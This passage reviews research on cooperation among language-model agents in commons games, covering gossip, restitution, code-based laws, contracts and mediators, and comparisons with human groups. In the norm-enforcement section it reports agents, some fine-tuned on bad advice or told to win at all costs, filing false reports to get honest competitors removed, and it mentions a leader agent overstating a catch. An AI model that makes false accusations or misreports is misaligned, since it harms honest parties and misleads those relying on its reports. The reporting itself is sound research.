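Reproach should have more force if it changes how others treat the offender later. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with public gossip, mostly in donation games and a simulated market. In a donation game, one agent decides whether to give up $c$ so that another agent gains a larger benefit $b$. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor or take revenge, but it can tell everyone else what the donor did.

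Suppose every agent helps anyone who has never refused to help. A donor that helps pays $c$ now and receives $b$ in the next round. If it refuses, it saves $c$, but the gossip spreads and nobody helps it again. If $\gamma$ is how much the agent values the next round compared with this one, helping pays when

$$\gamma b \ge c$$

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3, an agent should help as long as it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. This holds only if recipients report truthfully and nobody knows which round is last. Gossip also has a babbling equilibrium, in which everybody ignores it and nobody helps.

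Zhu and colleagues found that without gossip, agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped each other, and GPT-4o Mini agents helped 36% of the time. Gossip consistently raised cooperation, and groups gradually shut out agents that kept refusing to help. Written messages worked better than a simple good or bad label, so the explanations in them seem to have helped the agents agree on what counts as bad conduct.

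In a donation game, agents can punish an offender by refusing to help, which also saves them money. In a shared fishery, they have nothing to withhold from Luke, so they can punish it only by fishing more themselves, which hurts everyone. Gossip also adds little information in GovSim, because the mayor already announces every catch.

A record of an agent's past defections can be less effective without gossip. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models a record of each new partner's past choices in four small social dilemmas. The agents captured 23% to 32% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% when they had no record and played only once. They nearly always refused to cooperate with a partner that had just defected, which is the penalty a reputation system needs. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that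 had no history, so agents were not rewarded for cooperating.

### Taking back the fish

*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) added one greedy outsider to a group of language-model agents in a fishing game. The stock fell to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure. The experimenters then let the agents vote to sanction the outsider, and a majority vote returned its catch to the water at once. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight runs per condition. Ejecting the outsider or returning the fish after a delay worked less well.

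GovSim's arithmetic gives a likely reason. If an outsider takes 50 tons from a full lake and four others take 10 each, 10 tons remain.

| Response | Stock at the start of the next month |
|---|---|
| Complain | 20 tons |
| Eject the outsider | 20 tons, for four agents |
| Return its catch after the fish have bred | 70 tons |
| Return its catch before the fish breed | 100 tons |

Ejecting the outsider prevents another large catch, but the lake is still nearly empty. The remaining four would have to stop fishing for three months to let it refill. If the outsider took 60 tons instead of 50, no fish would be left to breed, and the lake could be saved only by returning fish to it immediately.

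In the 24-ton case, returning Luke's first catch at once would have left 60 tons in the lake, enough for it to refill to 100 tons by the start of the second month instead of 70. The group would still have needed a lower limit than 15 tons each.

Restitution can protect the lake even if the outsider breaks the agreement every month, as long as the others keep voting to undo the damage. The improvement is therefore good evidence that enforcement preserves the resource, but weak evidence that it makes agents keep the agreement.

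Talk didn't fail completely. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone, so some recent models may need enforcement less than others. But partial restraint may not be enough if one agent can take most of the lake.

### Laws written in code

A group that makes overfishing impossible does not need to punish it. In Rehm's version of GovSim, agents propose laws as short computer programs. The software tests each program on a copy of the game and shows the agents a summary of its effects. If a majority approves the law, the software applies it every round.

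The comparison groups could talk but couldn't make laws, so the experiment measures what enforceable rules add to conversation. When the lake could feed everyone, 75.0% of runs with law-making lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs without it. This evidence is only suggestive. A gap that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time in a single comparison, but Rehm made six main comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21%.

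Groups overfished in 20.8% of months without laws and 19.8% with them, so preventing overfishing may not have been the main way the laws helped. Agents could also pass welfare laws that moved resources to poorer members, and these may have prevented some starvation without changing the total catch.

When the lake could not feed everyone, laws made no clear difference. Rehm attributes much of this to the voting. Across games with plentiful and scarce fish, agents were much readier to pass some kinds of law than others:

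| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removing a member the preview named | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removing a member if a condition was met later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm then varied only the timing of one removal law. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview showed which agent it would remove, and 55% of the time when the removal would come in a later round and the preview showed no one.

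This suggests that a group should settle its penalties before anyone breaks the rules. If the agents wait until Luke has overfished, they will have to vote against him by name. However, many of Rehm's removal laws were meant to save a lake that was too small for five agents. Agents may be more willing to punish an agent that has cheated, and they evidently voted to take back the greedy outsider's catch.

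The effect is less clear when each agent has to punish others at its own expense. In the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, an agent can pay to reduce an offender's earnings. They tested these penalties with simple programs that followed fixed rules. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the resource ran down faster. They didn't repeat this test with language models, so it doesn't show whether language-model agents would punish often enough, or choose the right targets, to make a difference.

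### Contracts and mediators

A contract changes what each agent earns, so that keeping the agreement becomes the selfish choice. Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts in their four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose the two players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. A lone defector ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the player that cooperated gets 2. Cooperating now gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The players don't have to trust each other, as long as something outside the game collects the payment.

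A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates the decision to it, following a plan it has published in advance. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for the one who delegates if only one does. Under that plan, a player who delegates can't be exploited by one who doesn't.

Tewolde and colleagues had each agent propose a contract or mediator. The agents voted on the proposals, then decided whether to accept the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator. The researchers also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. In this table, 0% is what agents get if everyone defects, and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

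| Condition | Average across models | After users switch to better earners |
|---|---|---|
| One game, nothing added | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with records of the partners and of their past partners | 23% | not calculated |
| New partners, with the partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same players | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

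Contracts did better than mediators on average, but their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Some of the gap arises because weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have helped them, while almost every agent accepted the winning contract.

In the last column, repeated play with the same partners reached 99% without any contract, mediator or conversation, once the models that handled it badly had dropped out. This is a reason to be cautious about how much enforcement the agents need. But these games had only two or three players, so retaliation harmed fewer bystanders than it would in a fishery.

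None of these agents could chat, so an enforceable contract can work without conversation, at least in a small game where one good proposal is enough. A fishery would be harder, because the sustainable quota changes with the stock, and a contract that set the quota too high would hold the agents to overfishing until the stock collapsed.

A contract could still remove the temptation to overfish when the lake is full. If the group forgives Kate for taking 20 tons and shares the burden of restoring the lake, she ends the year 6 tons ahead. If a contract made her hand over 7 tons for the breach, she would end it 1 ton behind. But the contract would bind her only if she signed it, and a greedy outsider could refuse to sign. A majority can take back an outsider's catch without the outsider's consent.

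### What each mechanism needs

Apart from reproach, each of these mechanisms depends on a power that GovSim doesn't give its agents.

| Mechanism | Information it needs | Who has to agree | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reproach | Who caught how much | Nobody | None |
| Gossip | Honest accounts of past conduct | Enough agents to shun the offender | Agents can refuse to deal with someone |
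| Restitution | Each catch, before the fish breed | A majority | Someone can return fish to the lake |
| Catch limit in code | The current stock, to set a safe limit | A majority | The software can refuse a larger catch |
| Contract | Who broke the terms | Everyone who is to be bound | Someone can collect payments |
| Mediator | Its plan, and who has delegated | Each agent that delegates | The mediator can harvest for others |

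Monitoring is easy in GovSim because the mayor's reports are accurate. In one AgentElect group, the leader overstated the catch. If that group had been able to impose penalties, it could have punished agents for fish they never caught.

Agents can also use penalties to harm each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report each other for breaking rules in a fishery, a social media marketing contest and a competition between chatbots. A single report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing more. Half the agents in each group were bad actors, and some of these ran on a model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games.

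In the two business simulations, the agents trained this way filed false reports against their competitors, and the software removed honest agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because overfishing leaves fewer fish for all the other agents, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. But agents that were simply told to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too.

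Ye and Steinhardt got better results when the software judged each agent by its whole record. It kept a reliability score for every agent and lowered the score more sharply with each false report. Their best mechanism removed honest agents half as often as the simple one while removing the same share of bad actors, though no design worked best in every setting.

Returning an agent's catch to the lake may be harder to abuse than removing the agent. If five agents each take 10 tons from a full lake and three of them vote to return Kate's catch, her accusers gain nothing, because the lake would have refilled to 100 tons anyway. In a depleted lake they would gain, because each returned ton becomes two by the next month if there is room for it. Agents are therefore most tempted to make false accusations when fish are scarce.

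## How do language-model groups compare with human groups?

When researchers put people and GPT-4 agents in the same commons, people looked after it better. Communication helped the agents more than it helped the people, but the agents still did worse with communication than people did without it.

### Six trees and a greedy bot

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used a video game called Commons Harvest. Players try to collect as many apples as they can from six trees, which hold up to 64 apples in all. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left on the tree. If someone takes a tree's last apple, the tree disappears for good.

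The experimenters added two threats. One was a bot that harvested without restraint throughout the game. The other was a random loss of apples, which happened one, two or three times per game and removed each apple with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%. These losses did not affect trees with only one apple, so trees mostly disappeared because a player or the bot had picked them bare.

Every group played nine scenarios, which combined three loss frequencies with three severities, in order from one mild loss to three severe losses. People could learn from practice. After each scenario, the agents answered 20 questions about what had happened, and the software saved the useful answers as memories for the next scenario.

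In the condition with communication, people sent voice messages of up to ten seconds while they played. They pressed one of six keys to mark each message as information, a question, their own plan, a proposal for the group, an agreement, or a comment on an agreement. The agents could write up to 50 words at each step, using the same six types.

The paper's main text does not give the group size or the number of human groups, so readers will find it hard to judge how much of a small difference between conditions could be due to chance.

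### The resilience score

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues wanted to measure how well a group copes with losses, so they adapted a score from the team's earlier paper, *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024). It compares a group's performance after a loss with a baseline from games without losses:

$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_i + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

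Here $t_i$ is the time of the loss, $\Delta t_f$ is how long performance keeps falling, and $\Delta t_r$ is the time from the worst point to the end. $F$ and $G$ are the group's performance in those two periods, as fractions of the baseline.

Suppose the loss comes at step 100 of 250 and the worst point is at step 150. If the group has 60% of the baseline number of apples while things get worse and 80% afterwards, it scores $(100 + 0.6 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 100)/250 = 0.84$. The time before the loss counts as perfect. (The formula printed in 2025 multiplies by the length of each period twice, so a group that lost nothing would not score 1. The 2024 version doesn't have this problem and is presumably what the researchers calculated.)

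They calculate this score for four measures: apples left, trees left, how equally the players shared the apples, and how regularly each player got to eat. They combine the four with a harmonic mean, which penalizes a single bad result. A group that scores 1 on three measures and 0.25 on the fourth gets 0.57, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.81.

In the 2024 paper, each system's baseline was its own performance without losses. That would favor a group that strips the orchard anyway, since a random loss can't make its results much worse. The 2025 experiment therefore used the same baseline for all four groups (people and agents, with and without communication). For each measure, the researchers averaged five games per group, took the median over time, and then took the median of the four results.

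The shared baseline solves one problem, but it also means that part of any gap between people and agents may come from how they harvest in normal times rather than how they cope with losses. Suppose the four groups typically have 50, 46, 30 and 10 apples when there are no losses. The baseline is then 38, halfway between the middle two. People who fall from 50 apples to 40 are still above the baseline, while agents that stay at 30 are at 79% of it, although they have lost nothing.

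### People left the last apple

People scored high in all nine scenarios, and communication improved their scores only modestly. The silent agents did worse as losses became more frequent and severe. Agents that could communicate did better at every level, but their scores still fell sharply when losses were both frequent and severe.

The numbers of apples and trees left, which don't depend on the baseline, show the same ordering. People left more of both than the agents did, with or without communication. Communication clearly increased what the agents left, but not to the human level. For people, its effect on apples and trees was too small to distinguish from chance.

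People and agents ate apples about equally often. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the difference between them lies in the last apple on each tree, which people tended to leave and agents tended to take.

People then played a harder game that lasted four times as long and had slower regrowth. With communication, they scored above 0.79 in every scenario, and on average about 60% of the trees were standing. The agents didn't play this version because they usually exhausted the orchard within the original 250 steps.

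The scores for single scenarios are probably very noisy. The slides *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado* (Chacón Chamorro, 2025) give GPT-4 agents' scores from the earlier study, where each system had its own baseline. With one loss per game, the agents scored 0.87, 0.66 and 0.97 as the loss became more severe, so they did best in what should have been the hardest scenario. They averaged about 0.4 with two or three losses. Agents that had learned the game by trial and error averaged 0.85 or more at each frequency of loss.

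### What the orchard can't tell us about talk

Speaking aloud can't be the main reason people did better, because silent people also outperformed agents that could write to each other. The way the agents saw the orchard may explain more of the difference. People looked at a picture, while software turned each agent's view into a grid of characters and then into a short description in words. An agent with an incomplete description could take a tree's last apple without knowing it was the last. GovSim avoids this problem by giving agents the stock as a number.

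The agents also took turns, while people had to play and talk at the same time, which should have made the task harder for people. Every group played the scenarios in the same order, so the agents' decline could come partly from the memories they had built up rather than from the harsher losses.

Talk helped people surprisingly little, given how much it had helped in decades of laboratory experiments. One reason is that people who couldn't talk were already doing well, so talk could add little. People can easily find the rule "leave one apple on each tree" on their own, but in Ostrom's experiments they had to calculate the best total investment and plan how to divide it.

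The content of the messages may be another reason. Both people and agents mostly passed on information about the orchard. People asked more questions and agents announced their own plans more often, but both rarely made proposals for the group or reached agreements. In GovSim and the Indiana experiments, groups usually did agree on limits. The orchard study therefore provides little evidence on whether people or agents keep a negotiated quota.

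Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also found that human and agent messages differed in wording and meaning, which they suggest could make it harder for people and agents to coordinate. However, the people spoke Spanish and the agents wrote English. The software that compared the messages is meant to place equivalent sentences from different languages close together, but any failure to do so would exaggerate the difference.

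Their suggestion that the agents' weaknesses may extend beyond GPT-4 is plausible for models of that period, but newer models have done much better in GovSim. Nobody seems to have tested these newer models in this version of the orchard.

### Gossip and exclusion, simulated

Another way to compare the two is to repeat a human experiment with agents and check whether the results match. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) did this in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, using a 2014 public goods experiment by Feinberg, Willer and Schultz.

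In each round, four players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The experimenters double the fund and divide it equally, so players get back only half a point for each point they contribute. Everyone then moves to a new group. In a second condition, players can send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners. In a third, players who have read the notes can also vote to exclude someone from the next round, which takes two votes.

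Cross and colleagues ran five simulations of 24 GPT-4o agents. They gave each agent a personality and had it reason about the other players before deciding. These agents reproduced only three of the six patterns they were looking for in the human results. Adding a question about the best strategy raised this to five. The table shows the average contribution over six rounds, out of a possible 60 points:

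| Condition | People | Agents without the strategy question | Agents with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 17.5 | 27.4 | 12.5 |
| Gossip | 29.8 | 35.5 | 30.4 |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| Gossip, exclusion and discussion | not tested | not tested | 38.2 |

The agents with the strategy question contributed more when gossip was possible and even more when exclusion was possible. Like people's contributions, theirs fell over time in the basic game and rose over time with exclusion. With gossip alone, people gradually contributed less, but the agents' contributions held steady.

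Matching five of the six patterns is less impressive than it sounds, because the added question gives a strong hint. It tells the agents to focus selfishly on their own earnings and asks whether they should become more or less cooperative as the rounds go on, "given the condition you are in". The question added two patterns to the match, the decline over the rounds of the basic game and the difference between gossip with exclusion and gossip alone. Cross and colleagues also chose this design after comparing several with the human data, so some of the match comes from fitting.

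The agents' contributions also varied far less than people's. The standard deviation in each condition was about 15 to 17 points for people and 4 to 7 for the agents, even though each agent had its own personality. A simulation can match the human average and still have too few of the very selfish or very generous members who often determine what happens to a commons.

Cross and colleagues then let the agents hold an open discussion before each round. Contributions rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points, about 7%, with the largest gain in the first round, when the agents had no history to go on. The paper reports a less than 0.1% probability of a gap that large by chance, but its statistical test treats the 120 agents as independent. Agents in the same simulation influence one another, and there were only five simulations, so the result is less certain than the published figure implies.

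When the paper came out, nobody had yet tested its prediction about how discussion affects people. Even with discussion, the agents contributed less than people had with only gossip and exclusion.

### Agreeing because they are alike

Identical agents may reach an agreement without persuading one another. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with a naming game. Twenty-four agents met in random pairs, each proposed one of ten names, and the experiment measured how long it took for nearly all pairs to match. People settle on a name through repeated encounters, but copies of a model seemed to agree without them, apparently because they all favoured the same name from the start.

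Every agent had received the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, groups using seven of the eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and groups using the eighth no longer agreed reliably. So the agents could still work out a shared name, but much of their earlier speed had come from seeing the names in the same order.

A fishing quota of 10 tons could spread through a GovSim group for the same reason, since all five agents read the same rules. Mixing models or varying the order of the rules would help show how much the conversation contributes.

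Bin Tareaf also found that in a public goods game, eight out of eleven models made first contributions close to the human average, but none matched people's contributions at the end. A commons usually fails after several rounds, so a realistic first harvest is weak evidence that agents will behave realistically for the rest of the game.

Language-model groups don't differ from human groups in a consistent direction, so no fixed correction would turn a result about agents into one about people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that it describes as comparing models with people in strategic games, although at least one had no human participants. Models were fairer or more cooperative than people in some studies and worse at coordinating in others. In Port of Mars, Slumbers and colleagues found that their agents' ranking of different kinds of groups matched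 people's for dirty cards but not for maintenance.

### Which human explanations have been tested?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why talk helps people. Experiments with models cover some of them fairly well and others hardly at all:

| Explanation | Tested in language models? |
|---|---|
| Talk gives people the right number | Yes. Stating the sustainable catch rescued many GovSim groups |
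| Talk tells everyone what the group will do | Partly, by comparing public and private messages |
| Talk creates group feeling | Partly. Prompts describing friendly relationships helped some groups, but talk did not create them |
| People protect their reputation | Partly, with gossip and with hidden choices |
| Talk lets people recognize who is cooperative | No |
| People dislike breaking a promise | No. Experiments have counted broken promises without a group that made none |
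| Talk carries threats | No |

The best evidence on public and private messages comes from Seyedin and colleagues. In groups of identical agents without a manager, cooperation averaged 59% without communication and 92% when agents could send public messages. When they could send only private messages, it averaged 70%, and Gemini's rate fell to 31.5%, from 55.5% without communication. Agents can make promises in private too, so promises alone don't explain the difference. A public message also lets each agent know that all the others have read the same plan.

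Agents respond to being watched, at least when they have personalities. In another simulation by Cross and colleagues, agents could pay to punish a stranger's selfishness. About 65% did so when a future partner would hear of it, compared with 49% when nobody would. This supports a role for reputation, but the agents weren't negotiating, so it doesn't show that talk works through reputation.

Discomfort at lying is harder to test, because keeping a promise is often in a player's own interest. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either GPT-5.2 or another person. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

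Each player got 30 points per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, and a lone defector got 37. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Against a partner who never forgives, cooperating throughout earns 150 points on average and defecting throughout earns $37 + 17 \times 4 = 105$, so a selfish person would keep the promise too.

An experiment could test whether models keep to a quota because they promised to or because it gives them a plan. One set of agents would receive the quota as their own promise, and the other would receive the same quota as an announcement from the software. If both sets kept to it equally well, having promised would make no difference. The experiment should include an announced last round, when agents can gain by breaking the promise.

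### What would a fair comparison need?

Anwar and Georgalos came close to a matched comparison by pairing people with either GPT-5.2 or another person, using the same software and the same free-form chat before every round. People paired with GPT-5.2 cooperated 49% of the time without chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with GPT-5.2, but by the last three games the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

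The experiment had no pairs of people who couldn't chat, so it can't show whether talk helps more with a machine than with a person. It also had no pairs of machines. In addition, a pair faces an easier problem than a group sharing a lake.

GovSim would be a convenient place to run the full comparison because it is already entirely text-based. Five people could read the rules, then enter their catches and chat through the same text interface as the agents. Groups of people and groups of agents would each play with and without chat, under the same instructions and with no extra hints. The game should be hard enough that both kinds of group fail about half the time without chat, because people who already do well without talking have little to gain from it.

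Talking face to face has raised cooperation far more than exchanging messages has, so people limited to written chat would lose much of what makes conversation effective. That is a reason to add a condition in which people speak. Another comparison could have some people play under their own names and others under invented ones, which would show how much they care about what the others will think of them afterwards.

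Experimenters could also swap the conversations, so that agents choose their catches after reading a human group's discussion, and people choose theirs after reading the agents' discussion. This would show whether agents and people differ in what they say or in how they respond to what is said. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025) made only the first of these swaps, in a group exercise without a commons. Its models read transcripts of human discussions, partly because discussions written by models developed in ways that the human ones did not.

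Such an experiment would have to be fairly large, because members of a group influence each other, so each group counts as one observation. If talk raised survival from 50% to 80%, researchers would need about 40 groups in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. The two human conditions would therefore require 400 people. Piatti and colleagues ran only five groups of agents for each model and scenario. Researchers would need roughly twice as many groups in every condition to detect a 30-percentage-point difference between the effect of talk on people and its effect on agents.
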